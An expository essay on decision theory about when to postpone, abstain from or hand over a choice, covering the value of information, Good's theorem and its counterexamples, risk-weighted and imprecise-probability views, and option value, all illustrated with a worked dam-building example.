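# When to Refrain from Choosing: Waiting, Abstaining and Keeping Options Open in Decision Theory

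## What counts as refraining from a choice

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the results of the choice are uncertain. The agent may be a person, a firm, a government or anything else able to deliberate and act. Most of the theory concerns which of several options to take. A smaller literature, spread across economics, philosophy, statistics and psychology, concerns when it is better for an agent to take none of them yet and instead wait, look for more information, decline to answer or let somebody else decide. That literature has no agreed vocabulary, and its most common term, "deferring", covers several different things.

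### Options, utilities and trees

An option is something the agent could do. A state is a way the world might be that the agent does not control but that affects how an option turns out. Taking an option in a given state produces an outcome. The agent has a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome. Utility is a number for how much the agent values the outcome.

That number has to show how strongly someone prefers one option to another, as well as how the options rank. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To measure the strength of these preferences, we find the chance of Cardiff at which a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam appeals to the traveller exactly as much as Bangkok does. If that chance is three in four, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up the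 scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with degrees of temperature, so a utility of 0 means nothing by itself and only the relative sizes of the gaps between options matter.

The expected utility of an option is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by its probability:

EU(option) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …

The orthodox rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose a valley council is considering a dam. Building it has a 0.6 probability of a net benefit worth +10 to the council and a 0.4 probability of a net harm worth −8. Leaving the valley alone is worth 0 in either case.

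| Option | Dam would pay off (0.6) | Dam would do harm (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | +10 | −8 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 |
| Leave the valley alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding 5 to every outcome in the table would give 7.8 against 5, and building would still be ahead by 2.8.

When one choice leads to another, a table is no longer enough, so theorists draw a tree that branches wherever the agent chooses or chance intervenes. They solve it by starting at the last choice, working out what the agent will do there and what that is worth, and then stepping back to the choice before. The encyclopedia's example is Ulysses, who must sail past the island of the sirens on his way home to Ithaca and can either have himself tied to the mast or sail unbound. He does better tied up, because although sailing unbound would leave him free to hear the song and then carry on home without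 humiliation, once he hears it he will want to stay on the island for ever. An option left open is therefore worth only what the agent will later do with it, which can be much less than it appears to be worth today.

### Four things called "not choosing"

*Confidence as a Source of Deferral* (Hill, 2015) describes a person who defers as leaving the decision to someone else, to his own future self or to nature. Because these are very different, it helps to separate four cases. The valley council could fall into any of them.

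The council might *do nothing for good*, either by rejecting the dam or by never getting round to discussing it. It might *postpone* the choice while remaining the body that will make it. It might *hand over* the choice to another body, such as a regional water board. *Abstaining* means withholding an answer, or an action that would have consequences, and saying so. The clearest example is an adviser, such as a geologist who is asked whether the rock under the dam will hold and replies that she cannot tell.

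| | Who chooses later | What the chooser knows by then | Which options survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing for good | Nobody | Makes no difference | Only what happens by itself |
| Postponing | The same agent | Today's knowledge plus whatever has turned up | All those that time has not removed |
| Abstaining | Whoever asked, if anyone | Today's knowledge, plus the fact that no answer came | Those that the asker still has |
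| Handing over | Another person or body | Whatever that body knows or can find out | Those within its mandate |

According to the entry on abstaining, announcing an abstention matters because silence may be taken for approval. A council that knows its geologist would not commit herself can hire a second one.

Postponing a choice or handing it over also shifts the work of deciding. Sunstein (2023), in *Second-Order Decisions*, examines strategies people adopt in advance to avoid facing a hard choice on the spot. He classes delegation as "Low-High" because it demands little thought from the person who delegates and possibly a great deal from whoever must decide in the end. The eventual decider may be a colleague or one's own future self. Flipping a coin, another strategy on Sunstein's list, spares the council its deliberations but commits it to an option as firmly as a vote would, so it is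 not refraining. A small, reversible step, also on the list, is partly refraining. A couple who live together before deciding on marriage act on part of the question and postpone the rest.

Other authors classify these cases differently. The psychological review *The psychology of doing nothing* (2003) lists choice deferral, status quo bias, omission bias and inaction inertia, which are patterns in how people behave rather than ways of arranging a later decision. In *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, Gerasimou (2016) uses "choice deferral" for taking none of the available options. He concedes that the term is slightly misleading, because his models are mostly static and the choice need not come up again. Since usage varies, it is safer to write "postpone" when the same agent will choose later and "hand over" when a different agent will.

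### The objection that not choosing is a choice

A sceptic will reply that all four are themselves choices, usually citing the philosopher William James. In *The Will to Believe* (1896), James discussed questions of belief that the intellect cannot settle. He held that leaving such a question open "is itself a passional decision", one that our feelings make just as they would decide yes or no.

James limited this claim to what he called genuine options, which must be living (both sides have some appeal), forced and momentous. Choosing between going out with an umbrella and going out without one is not forced, because one can stay at home. An option is trivial rather than momentous, in his terms, when among other things the decision can be reversed if it proves unwise. So his claim applies when there is no third course and the decision cannot be undone. The council is in that position if the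 builder's offer expires tonight. If it can take up the same offer next year, its choice is not forced.

A more general version comes from consequentialists, who judge options only by their results. The essay *better difference making views* argues that inaction has no special standing at a foundational level, because if only consequences matter, it is irrelevant whether an option is called an "action" or an "omission". This seems correct as far as it goes. A council that postpones brings about a year without a dam, with whatever floods or fisheries that year contains, so refraining needs its own row in the decision table, where it can be compared with the other options.

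The objection usually rests on a mistake about what belongs in that row. The 0 in the council's table is the value of giving up the dam, but a council that postpones can choose again next year, with what it has learned by then. Economists call the gain from being able to learn before a later choice, when no irreversible step has closed it off, quasi-option value. Entering postponement as 0 because the dam isn't built in either case treats postponing and giving up as the same branch of the tree.

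An agent may decline to choose because its preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options it ranks neither above the other, yet doesn't treat them as equally good. Many economists treat preference as nothing more than a pattern of choices. On that view an agent's preferences are automatically complete, so for any two options the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this follows only if the agent must choose, and that assumption is in dispute here.

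Gerasimou uses a story about the economist Thomas Schelling to show why it matters whether buying nothing counts as an option. Schelling went into a bookshop, found two attractive encyclopedias, could not decide between them and bought neither, although he would happily have bought either one had it been the only one there. If buying nothing is an option like the others, he chooses an encyclopedia over nothing when it is the only one on sale, but nothing over that same encyclopedia when there are two. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard test of consistency, which forbids choosing y when x is available if one has elsewhere chosen x when y was available. If buying nothing is instead the absence of a choice, there is no violation, because his purchases never contradict each other.

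How refraining is modelled matters only for some reasons for refraining. If a customer leaves a bookshop because every book is bad, the record of their choices is consistent under either model. The model matters when the customer cannot compare the books or finds the range overwhelming. Gerasimou therefore treats "decision" as the wider term, so that refraining is a decision but not a choice of any option on offer. Some experimental evidence supports this distinction. *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, by Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, reports an experiment with real goods in which active choices were generally more consistent among people who could defer choosing at a small cost than among those who had to choose. This suggests that some forced choices do not reflect a settled ranking of the options.

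Schelling's behaviour may still have been unwise. He went home with no encyclopedia, which he himself considered worse than going home with either. Gerasimou's argument shows that he did not contradict himself, but whether he did well depends on other facts, such as whether the shop was open the next day. The sceptic is therefore right that refraining has a disadvantage, but wrong to infer from it what the person who refrained preferred.

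Hill similarly distinguishes extrinsic reasons for deferring, which concern what someone will know or want later, from an intrinsic reason, which is being unsure now. His example of the intrinsic kind is an investor who pays a fund manager more than the manager's extra information is worth, perhaps because he lacks confidence. Hill leaves the consequences of deferring out of his basic model, but notes that an analysis of any actual case has to include them.

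### Stating the default first

The default is what happens if nobody chooses anything, and it differs widely from case to case. A valley without a dam stays roughly as it is, while a patient without treatment may get steadily worse. Suppose a treatment has the same odds and payoffs as the dam, measured against the patient's health today, so that giving it now is worth 2.8. If the illness would otherwise take her down to −5, doing nothing is worth −5, treatment is better by 7.8, and waiting is likely to leave her worse off each week. A doctor who copied the council's 0 for doing nothing into the patient's table would make delay look harmless.

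The same inaction can also leave two people in different positions. In another of Gerasimou's examples, two people ignore the same insurance offers. One already has a policy and stays insured, thereby keeping a definite option that can be compared with the offers, while the other has no policy and stays uninsured, having taken no option at all.

The same ambiguity arose in American environmental law. Federal rules required an agency's environmental impact statement to include a "no action" alternative, and the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) explained in 1981 guidance, now marked "withdrawn", that the phrase had two meanings. For an agency updating a land management plan with programmes already running, no action meant continuing current management. If the agency took it to mean abandoning those programmes, it would be comparing its plan with an option nobody was considering. For a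 proposal to build something new, like the council's dam, no action would naturally mean not building it.

Abstaining needs the same care, because somebody else's rules often set the default. If the council's practice is to go ahead unless an expert objects, the geologist who says she cannot tell has in effect let the dam through, but the same answer stops the dam if the council needs an expert's signature.

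Stating a default need not bring back the privilege for inaction that *better difference making views* warns against, though a consequentialist might worry that it does. The default enters the table as a forecast of what will happen and gets no bonus for being the default. Setting the undammed valley at 0 gives it no advantage either, because the zero of the utility scale is arbitrary.

### From now-or-never to not yet

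If the offer is now or never, the table's two rows cover the council's options, and it should build because 2.8 is greater than 0. If the council can wait a year, waiting adds a third branch to the tree, which the council must value by working back from the choice it will face at the end of the year.

Suppose the council learns nothing new during the year. It will then look at the same figures, build, and collect its 2.8 a year late, minus any losses from the delay, so waiting gains it nothing. The council therefore has to ask first whether information could change its choice. If it could, the next question is what the council would permanently lose by building now, since it would have little reason to wait if it could take the dam down at no cost. It then has to ask how long to wait, because each further year brings some loss and the council may learn less than it did the year before. All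 of this assumes that the council can rank a flooded valley against cheap power once it has the facts. It may find that it cannot, so it has to ask whether the options are comparable. It also has to ask who should decide, since the water board may have engineers and time that the council lacks.

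## Working out whether more information would change the decision

If the council would build the dam whatever it learned in the coming year, it has no reason to wait for more information. To value information, the council has to list what it could learn and work out what it would do in each case. The value of the information is the expected utility of making the best choice after learning it, minus the expected utility of the best choice without it.

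### Perfect and imperfect information

Suppose the council could find out for certain how the dam would turn out. With probability 0.6 it would learn that the dam will pay off, and would build it and get +10. With probability 0.4 it would learn that the dam will do harm, and would leave the valley alone for 0. The expected value of deciding with this information is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Building today has an expected value of 2.8, so the perfect information is worth 3.2, which equals the expected loss it prevents (a 0.4 chance of losing 8). No survey can be worth more than perfect information, so if a firm asks 4 for one, the council can turn it down without asking how good it is.

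Real advice can be wrong. Suppose the council hires a second geologist who will answer yes or no and is right 80 percent of the time, whichever answer is true. The probability that the dam would pay off and she says yes is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the other combinations are calculated the same way. Each cell below shows how much of an option's expected utility comes from the cases where she gives a particular answer.

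| | She says yes | She says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0.48 × 10 − 0.08 × 8 = 4.16 | 0.12 × 10 − 0.32 × 8 = −1.36 | 2.8 |
| Leave the valley alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the council follows her advice, it builds after a yes and doesn't build after a no, for an expected value of 4.16 + 0 = 4.16. This is 1.36 more than it would expect without her, so her opinion is worth 1.36. She saves the council from a harmful dam with probability 0.32, an expected gain of 2.56, but talks it out of a good one with probability 0.12, an expected loss of 1.2. The difference is again 1.36. She is worth hiring at a fee of 1 but not at 1.5. Iskandar (2026) notes in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* that analysts in medicine use calculations like this to set research priorities.

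A geologist who is right only 60 percent of the time is worth nothing at all. After a no from her, building still contributes 0.24 × 10 − 0.24 × 8 = 0.48, which is better than 0, so the council would build whatever she said. The break-even point lies where a no makes building and not building equally good. If q is her accuracy, that is where 6(1 − q) − 3.2q = 0, or q ≈ 0.65. Above that her opinion is worth 9.2q − 6. Being better than a coin flip is thus not enough. (A geologist who is right only 20 percent of the time is worth 1.36, because the council can do the opposite of what she advises.)

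A threshold shows this more quickly. Building is the better option as long as the probability that the dam pays off is above 4/9, or about 0.44. A no from the weaker geologist lowers the council's probability from 0.6 to 0.5, which still favors building, but a no from the better one lowers it to 0.27, which would change the decision. So before paying for advice, the council should ask whether any answer it might get could move the probability across 0.44.

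### Good's theorem

In these examples free information was sometimes useless but never harmful. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain conditions, free information is never harmful to an agent who maximises expected utility. The proof needs only a table like the one above, with a row for each option and a column for each thing the agent might learn.

An agent who chooses now has to pick one row and take its total. The row totals are the options' ordinary expected utilities, because the probabilities one expects to have after learning average out to the probabilities one has now. An agent who learns first finds out which column she is in and can pick the best entry there. Before learning, she can therefore expect the sum of the best entries in all the columns. In each column the best entry is at least as high as the entry in the row that the first agent picked, so the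 sum of the best entries can't be lower than that row's total. Writing f(j, k) for the entry in row j and column k:

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The average of the best values in each column is never lower than the highest average value of any single option. The two are equal when one option is best, or tied for best, in every column, as with the weaker geologist. In every other case, learning first is strictly better.

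Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out. Someone thinking of backing a horse can work out its chances from the jockey alone or from everything known about the race. Ayer was attacking the theory that probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. On that theory, both figures are correct relative to their evidence, so Ayer asked why we should prefer to bet using the second. Good answered that we can expect to do better by it. He had several forerunners, including the Warsaw logician Janina Hosiasson, who published a closely related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and the statistician L. J. Savage, who proved the theorem independently in 1954.

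The earliest known proof of this kind is in a short manuscript by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, published sixty years after his death as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). Ramsey assumed that an agent acts as well as she can given the probability p that some proposition is true, and plotted her expected advantage against p. He showed that the curve bends upwards. Learning something moves the agent to a higher or a lower p, and because the curve bends upwards, the average height of the two new points is greater than the height of the old one.

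The council has only two options, so its curve is flat at 0 up to p = 4/9 and then rises in a straight line, passing through 2.8 at p = 0.6. The better geologist moves p to 0.86 (with probability 0.56) or to 0.27 (with probability 0.44). The curve's heights at those points are 7.43 and 0, with a weighted average of 4.16. The weaker geologist moves p to 0.69 or 0.5. Both points lie on the rising line, so the weighted average of their heights is still 2.8 and the council gains nothing by consulting this geologist.

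All this concerns what the agent can expect before she learns, and she may still be unlucky, like a council that gives up a good dam after hearing a mistaken no. The theorem also concerns the search for new evidence, whereas Ayer had asked about using evidence one already has. Good replied that looking up one's own records is a free observation. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, think that he confused the maxim of seeking evidence with the maxim of basing beliefs on all the evidence one holds. The difference hardly matters for a council with an unread survey on its shelf.

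### The conditions

Good's proof depends on several conditions. The act of getting the information must not change the options, the value of any outcome or the probabilities of the states. The agent must have a single probability for each state. She must be certain that she will conditionalise, which means that when she learns something she will adopt the probabilities she previously held on the supposition that it was true, and that she will then maximise expected utility. The things she might learn must be mutually exclusive, so that she always knows which of them she has learned.

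The first condition is easy to break. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, by Schwarz, adapts an example from Bradley and Steele in which a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography could first look up who the villain is. Doing so would spoil the novel, so the reader sensibly declines. Some people would subtract this loss from the value of the information rather than call the case an exception to the theorem. The choice of description matters little as long as the calculation includes the loss.

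Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* retells a case in which breaking the last condition leads to a sure loss. An unmarked clock has one hand, which points in one of four directions, numbered 1 to 4. A glance from a distance leaves open the true direction and the two next to it. You may bet that the direction is even or that it is odd, winning 0.4 if you are right and losing 0.6 if you are wrong. If the hand points to 1, a glance leaves you with 4, 1 and 2. Two of those are even, so you bet on even and lose. The same happens at every position, so someone who looks is sure to lose 0.6, while someone who doesn't look makes no bet and loses nothing. This happens because the glance doesn't let you tell what your evidence is. If you could tell that it was "4, 1 or 2", you could work out that the hand was at 1.

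Evidence that is merely uncertain is less of a problem for the theorem. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends it to one way of updating on evidence that makes some states more likely than others without making any fact certain.

### When learning disturbs the thing one is learning about

Suppose the council can find out for certain whether the rock is sound by drilling into it, but the drilling may crack it. If drilling ruins sound rock with probability d, the council will end up with a dam worth +10 with probability 0.6 × (1 − d) and with nothing otherwise. The expected value of drilling is therefore 6(1 − d), which is less than the 2.8 expected from building without drilling if d is above about 0.53. The threshold is this high because the information from drilling is worth so much. With a less informative test, a lower risk of damage would be enough to make building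 without testing the better choice.

In other cases the decision to look itself gives you information. Schwarz describes a choice between a black box and a white box, before which you may check whether it is raining. The weather has no bearing on what the boxes contain. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected you to check, or $2 in the white box if she expected you not to. You think the two predictions equally likely. If you don't check, you take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you do check, you become confident that she foresaw it and take the black box, which by your present estimate is worth only $0.50, so you do better not to check.

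A similar case uses Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she expected you to take that box alone and leave another thousand dollars on the table. Suppose you may look inside the closed box first, and that her prediction took this into account. Anyone who looks will take the thousand as well, whatever they see, so looking is a sign that the box is empty. Under evidential decision theory, which values an act by how good a sign it is, you should therefore not look. Under causal decision theory, which values an act only by what it causes, this case is not an exception to Good's theorem, though the case of the two boxes and the rain still is.

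Predictors of this kind are rare, but the world often changes while one is finding out about it. Shaiderman and Solan (2026), in *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making*, consider a navy that must say where a submarine is on a certain day. Each day before that, it searches one sector and learns whether the submarine is there. Setting the day later allows more searches, but also gives the submarine more time to move. A longer search never makes the final answer worse if the chance of finding the submarine in each place stays the same from day to day, but it can if those chances are still shifting. In one of their examples, the prospects get worse with every day added. Any postponed choice carries this risk to some degree. If the council waits a year, it will be deciding about the valley as it is then, and may learn less about that from this year's measurements than it hopes.

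### When other people learn it too

Good's agent faces only nature, which doesn't respond to what she knows, but other people in a market do. Hirshleifer (1971) showed how much this can matter in *The Private and Social Value of Information*. He assumed perfect markets and asked how much a whole community should pay an outsider to tell everybody at once which future state will come about. His answer, as quoted in the blog post *social value of homo economicus* (2009), was "NONE."

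Even free, accurate information can do harm. Suppose one village harvests 100 tonnes in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, while another harvests 100 tonnes in a dry year and nothing in a wet one. Wet and dry years are equally likely, and each village values a harvest at the square root of its tonnage, so the first few tonnes matter most. If the villages agree beforehand to share, each is certain of 50 tonnes, worth about 7.1. But if both receive a reliable forecast before they sign an agreement, the village that is going to have the harvest no longer has any reason to share it. Before the forecast arrives, each village therefore has an even chance of 100 tonnes, worth 10, or nothing, so its expected value is 5 instead of about 7.1. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect.

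A village that got the forecast in secret could profit by trading with the other, so the private value of information can be far above its social value. Hirshleifer's result concerns people whose harvests are fixed, so that they can do nothing with the forecast except trade on it. If the villages could plant a different crop on hearing that the year would be dry, a public forecast might well be worth having. The blog post objects that the result "flies in the face of common sense and experience" and rests on a picture of perfect economic man, but the result is narrower than that objection suggests.

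The council should therefore consider who else will hear the geologist's answer. If a public yes leads landowners in the valley to raise their prices, the council must subtract the increase from the +10, so a report it keeps private may be worth more to it than one it publishes.

### Doubting one's own reaction

In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth gives a reason to doubt the stock defence of free information, which is that one can always ignore it. Good's agent has to be certain that she will conditionalise, and Neth argues that hardly anyone is entitled to such certainty. People neglect base rates, see streaks in random sequences and suffer strokes. Someone who knows this should allow some probability that she will misread what she learns, even if she never does.

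In Neth's example, Ann can bet on the second of two flips of a coin that may be biased. She can make a small bet that wins or loses 1, make a large one that wins 2 or loses 10, or not bet. At present she expects no gain from either bet. If she sees the first flip come up heads, she ought to think that the second will be heads with probability 2/3 and make the small bet on heads, worth 1/3 on average. But she allows a probability ε that she will become overconfident and make the large bet, which is worth −2 on average if the probability of heads is 2/3. (Neth puts her overconfident probability of heads at 0.9, but the two bets tie there, so it must be slightly higher for her to prefer the large one.) Seeing the first flip is then worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε. This is negative if ε is above 1/7, in which case Ann does better not to look.

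Information is most dangerous in this way when it should affect people a little but might affect them a lot. In the dam example, the weaker geologist says no with probability 0.48, and building is still worth 1 on average after she does. If there is a probability ε that the council will then lose its nerve and cancel, hearing her lowers the expected value by 0.48ε and brings no gain. With the better geologist, the same nervousness does no harm, because cancelling is the right response to her no. Neth's everyday cases are of the first kind: a blood marker that has gone up but is still normal, a student's name on an essay, and the daily price of one's shares. A social media feed that a company designs to influence its readers can also mislead them, even when every item on it is true.

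Neth's claim is about Ann now, who expects her later self to misread the evidence and plans for it, just as Ulysses planned for the sirens. Neth accepts that the later self would be irrational, so blaming her for the misreading doesn't answer his claim. His claim seems right. Philosophers often defend expected utility over its rivals on the ground that only the rivals ever imply that people should turn down free information. If Neth is right, expected utility sometimes implies this too, once the agent admits that she is fallible.

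### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

One of those rivals, the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk, offers a different explanation for refusing information, which applies even to people who are certain they will reason well. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, explain the theory by rewriting expected utility as the value of the worst outcome plus each possible improvement on it, weighted by the probability of doing at least that well. For the dam this gives −8 + 0.6 × 18 = 2.8, as before. Buchak lets agents alter those weights. A cautious agent might square them, and a council that did so would value building at −8 + 0.36 × 18 = −1.52, so it would not build.

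Suppose the weaker geologist offers this cautious council her opinion for free. A yes would raise the probability of success to 0.69 and the value of building to about +0.6, so the council would build only if she said yes. Before she speaks, listening to her carries a 0.16 chance of −8, a 0.48 chance of 0 and a 0.36 chance of +10. Under the cautious weighting, that is worth −8 + 0.84² × 8 + 0.36² × 10, or about −1.06, while not listening is worth 0. The council should therefore ask her not to speak, and would even pay her to keep quiet. An expected-utility council loses nothing by hearing the same opinion. The cautious council would be glad to hear the better geologist, whose opinion is worth about +1.08 to it. It would rather avoid any geologist whose accuracy is between roughly 57 and 70 percent, because she could persuade it to build without being reliable enough to make up for the risk.

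Buchak's theory has adherents because it fits preferences that many people have and will defend. The economist Maurice Allais gave the best-known example, which Campbell-Moore and Salow restate with a hundred lottery tickets. Most people would rather have a certain $1,000 than a lottery in which ten tickets pay $2,000, 89 pay $1,000 and one pays nothing. But if the 89 tickets pay nothing under either option, many of them would rather have ten chances of $2,000 than eleven of $1,000. Expected utility theory rules out this combination, since in each choice the 89 tickets pay the same under both options, but Buchak's weights allow it. They also imply that somebody who chose the certain $1,000 should not want to know whether her ticket is one of the other eleven, because she would switch to the lottery if it were.

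Buchak's explanation is that relevant evidence nearly always carries some risk of misleading you, in the sense that you choose a worse act than you would have without it. For an expected-utility maximiser, the possible benefit always outweighs that risk, but it may not for someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Other theories share the problem. Peter Wakker showed in 1988 that any theory that lets outcomes common to two options affect the choice between them will sometimes advise against free information. He and others have treated this as an objection to such theories. Buchak suggested that refusing evidence might be sensible in practice but still a failing in someone who cares about the truth. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that, on her theory, refusing it can be commendable even for that person.

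Ye proposes a solution. Evidence gives an agent more plans to choose from, because she keeps all her old plans and can now also make her action depend on what she learns. The cautious council could listen to the geologist while firmly planning to leave the valley alone whatever she says. If it is certain to keep to whichever plan looks best at the start, more evidence can't hurt it, on either Buchak's theory or expected utility theory. Campbell-Moore and Salow grant that this kind of resoluteness preserves the value of evidence, though "somewhat trivially". Their qualification seems fair, because if the geologist says yes, the council will want to build, and somebody will have to hold it to its original plan.

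### When there is no single probability

All the calculations so far have used exact probabilities. Where the evidence doesn't support an exact figure, many philosophers and statisticians represent an agent's beliefs by a set of probability functions, and say that her probabilities are imprecise. Free information can make such an agent less sure, whatever she learns.

Bradley and Steele demonstrate this with two urns, X and Y, each holding ten marbles. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but you have no idea how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin picks an urn, somebody draws a marble from it, and you may bet that the marble is black, winning 3 if it is and losing 1 if it isn't. However the marbles are divided, the probability of black is exactly 0.5. The bet has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, so you should take it.

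Suppose that before betting you can learn for free which urn the coin picked. If it is X, the probability of black becomes the proportion of black marbles in X. You know nothing about that proportion, so the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, and the value of the bet could be anything from −1 to 3. The same is true if it is Y. Whichever urn it is, learning this changes your probability of black from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1, an effect that statisticians call dilation.

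The right response depends on how you choose when your probabilities are imprecise. One cautious rule, gamma-maximin, is to take the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Once you know the urn, the lowest expected utility is −1 for betting and 0 for not betting, so you won't bet. You can foresee this, so learning is worth 0 to you and staying ignorant is worth 1. Gamma-maximin therefore implies that you should pay any price below 1 to avoid being told which urn it is.

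Grünwald and Halpern (2004), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that ignoring information can be sensible in such a situation. They imagine a doctor who knows how common flu and tuberculosis are among her patients and then learns where a patient lives. The neighbourhood probably has some bearing on the diagnosis, but she has no idea what. Suppose the probability of tuberculosis is 1/3. If she ignores the address and diagnoses flu, she will be wrong a third of the time. If she instead allows for every possible connection between address and disease, she loses what she knew before. If she then guards against the worst case, she will toss a coin and be wrong half the time. The council could make the same mistake if it is sure of its 0.6 but has no idea how a new kind of satellite reading relates to the rock. Looking at the reading could make it give up a dam worth 2.8.

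Since the doctor can ignore the address, it is unclear why anyone would pay not to hear it. Bradley and Steele take up this question by treating a person with imprecise probabilities as a committee, with one member for each probability function in the set. Mrs. Black is sure that all the black marbles are in urn X, and Mr. White is sure that they are all in urn Y. Each has precise probabilities, so by Good's theorem each would like to know the urn if the later choice were theirs alone. But the committee will make that choice, and by the cautious rule it will refuse the bet whichever urn it is. They therefore agree to pay not to learn the urn, although both think the information useful. The same can happen in a real council, whose members may each want a survey but fear what the council will decide after seeing it.

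Bradley and Steele propose replacing the cautious rule with a more permissive one, which excludes an option only if another has a higher expected utility on every probability function in the set. Once you know the urn, neither betting nor refusing has the higher expected utility on every function, so both are allowed and you can't predict which you will choose. According to Mrs. Black, learning the urn could then be worth anything from −0.5, if you bet only when it is Y, to 1.5, if you bet only when it is X. Paying a small fee to stay ignorant is worth slightly less than 1, which lies inside that range, so the rule allows both learning and paying. They prove that the permissive rule never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence. They add that, according to earlier results, no other rule for imprecise probabilities does better.

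This may be the best result available, but it is a considerable concession. Bradley and Steele started from the idea that it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, yet their final rule permits it. By the arithmetic just given, it even permits paying 1.4 to stay ignorant before a bet worth only 1.

Iskandar's 2026 paper addresses the practical question of what figure an analyst should report for the value of information when the evidence supports a set of probabilities. He distinguishes two figures. One is the range of values the information would have for people with precise probabilities, taking each probability function in the set in turn. The other is its value to somebody who follows a particular rule, such as gamma-maximin. The two can differ greatly. Suppose the council must build at one of two sites, exactly one of which has sound rock, and that building there is worth 1 and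 building at the other site is worth 0. The council knows only that the probability that the northern site is sound lies between 0.2 and 0.8. For people with precise probabilities in that range, learning which site is sound is worth between 0.2 and 0.5. A council that follows gamma-maximin can guarantee an expected value of only 0.2 at either site today, but would be certain of 1 if it knew which was sound, so the information is worth 0.8 to it, more than to any of those people. If the council may also choose the site by tossing a coin, it can already guarantee an expected value of 0.5, and the value of the information drops to 0.5. Iskandar notes that allowing random choices can change the value under a rule but never the range.

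He also shows that perfect information never has a negative value under the cautious rule. Dilation comes from partial information, such as the name of the urn but not its contents. He values information by comparing plans made before it arrives, including the plan of doing the same thing whatever one learns. By that measure, learning the urn is worth 0 rather than −1, because one of the plans is to bet regardless. Bradley and Steele's agent can't rely on that plan, since she will choose afresh once she knows the urn. The value of information to a cautious agent with imprecise probabilities therefore depends on whether she can commit to a plan in advance.

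## Valuing delay when a step cannot be undone

The council can use what it learns only while it still has a choice to make. If it builds the dam and a survey then shows that the dam does harm, the council can act on the survey only if it can take the dam down again. By building now, the council therefore gives up the chance to decide later with better information, and the usual calculation leaves out this loss.

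Two economics papers from 1974 showed that a project with a positive expected value may still be better postponed if its future benefits are uncertain, it cannot be undone, and more will be known before the next chance to carry it out. One was *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and the other was by Claude Henry. The result holds even for an agent who cares only about expected value. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy in such cases "will generally involve some restriction of the activity".

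### What waiting is worth to the council

Waiting can be worthwhile for more than one reason. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates the reasons with a two-period model. The decision maker can build the dam now, in which case it stands in both periods, or leave the valley alone and choose again in the second period. Suppose that the council would have to wait a year, that by then it would know for certain how the dam would turn out, and that its discount factor is 0.9, meaning it values anything a year away at 0.9 of the same thing today.

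| What the council does | Expected value today |
|---|---|
| Gives up the dam for good | 0 |
| Builds now | 2.8 |
| Waits a year, learns nothing and builds | 0.9 × 2.8 = 2.52 |
| Waits a year, learns the truth and builds only if the dam will pay off | 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 5.4 |

The council does better by 2.6 if it waits and learns than if it builds now. Waiting avoids an expected loss of 3.2 but reduces the expected gain of 6 by a tenth, or 0.6.

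Traeger defines four quantities from figures like these. The net present value, 2.8, is the value of building now rather than never. The *simple option value* is the value of being able to build next year, even if the council learns nothing in the meantime, which is 2.52 − 0 = 2.52. The *quasi-option value* is the value that learning adds if the council waits, which is 5.4 − 2.52 = 2.88. This is the 3.2 that perfect information was worth to the council in the previous section, discounted by a year.

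The *real option value* comes from the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. It compares the best the council can do if it is free to wait with the best it can do if it must choose now or never:

real option value = max(build now, wait and learn) − max(build now, never build)

For the council, that is 5.4 − 2.8 = 2.6. Fisher argued in 2000 that this measure and the quasi-option value were equivalent, but Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that they are not. The two are equal in some cases, such as when building now has a value of exactly zero.

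Under Traeger's rule, the council should build now only if building now is worth more than the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value. Building now is worth 2.8, which is less than 2.88 + 2.52 = 5.4, so the council should wait.

The simple option value is easy to forget. Suppose that waiting a year would bring only the opinion of the better geologist, who is right 80 percent of the time. Her advice is worth 1.36, or 1.22 after discounting. The council can also still build next year, which is worth 2.52 even without her advice. Waiting is therefore worth 3.74 in total, more than the 2.8 from building now, so the council should wait. If it compared only the quasi-option value of 1.22 with the 2.8, it would build at once. With the weaker geologist, whose opinion is worth nothing, waiting is worth only 2.52 and the council should build now. The real option value is then 0 rather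 than −0.28, because the council does not have to wait. A geologist's opinion has some value to the council if she is right at least 65 percent of the time, but she must be right about 69 percent of the time to justify a year's delay.

With full learning, waiting can be the better choice even if delay destroys much of its value. Waiting would be worth 6 if delay destroyed none of it, so building now is better only if delay destroys more than about 53 percent of that value. Discounting already takes 10 percent, which leaves 5.4. Other losses would have to take more than about 48 percent of that remainder to make building now the better choice.

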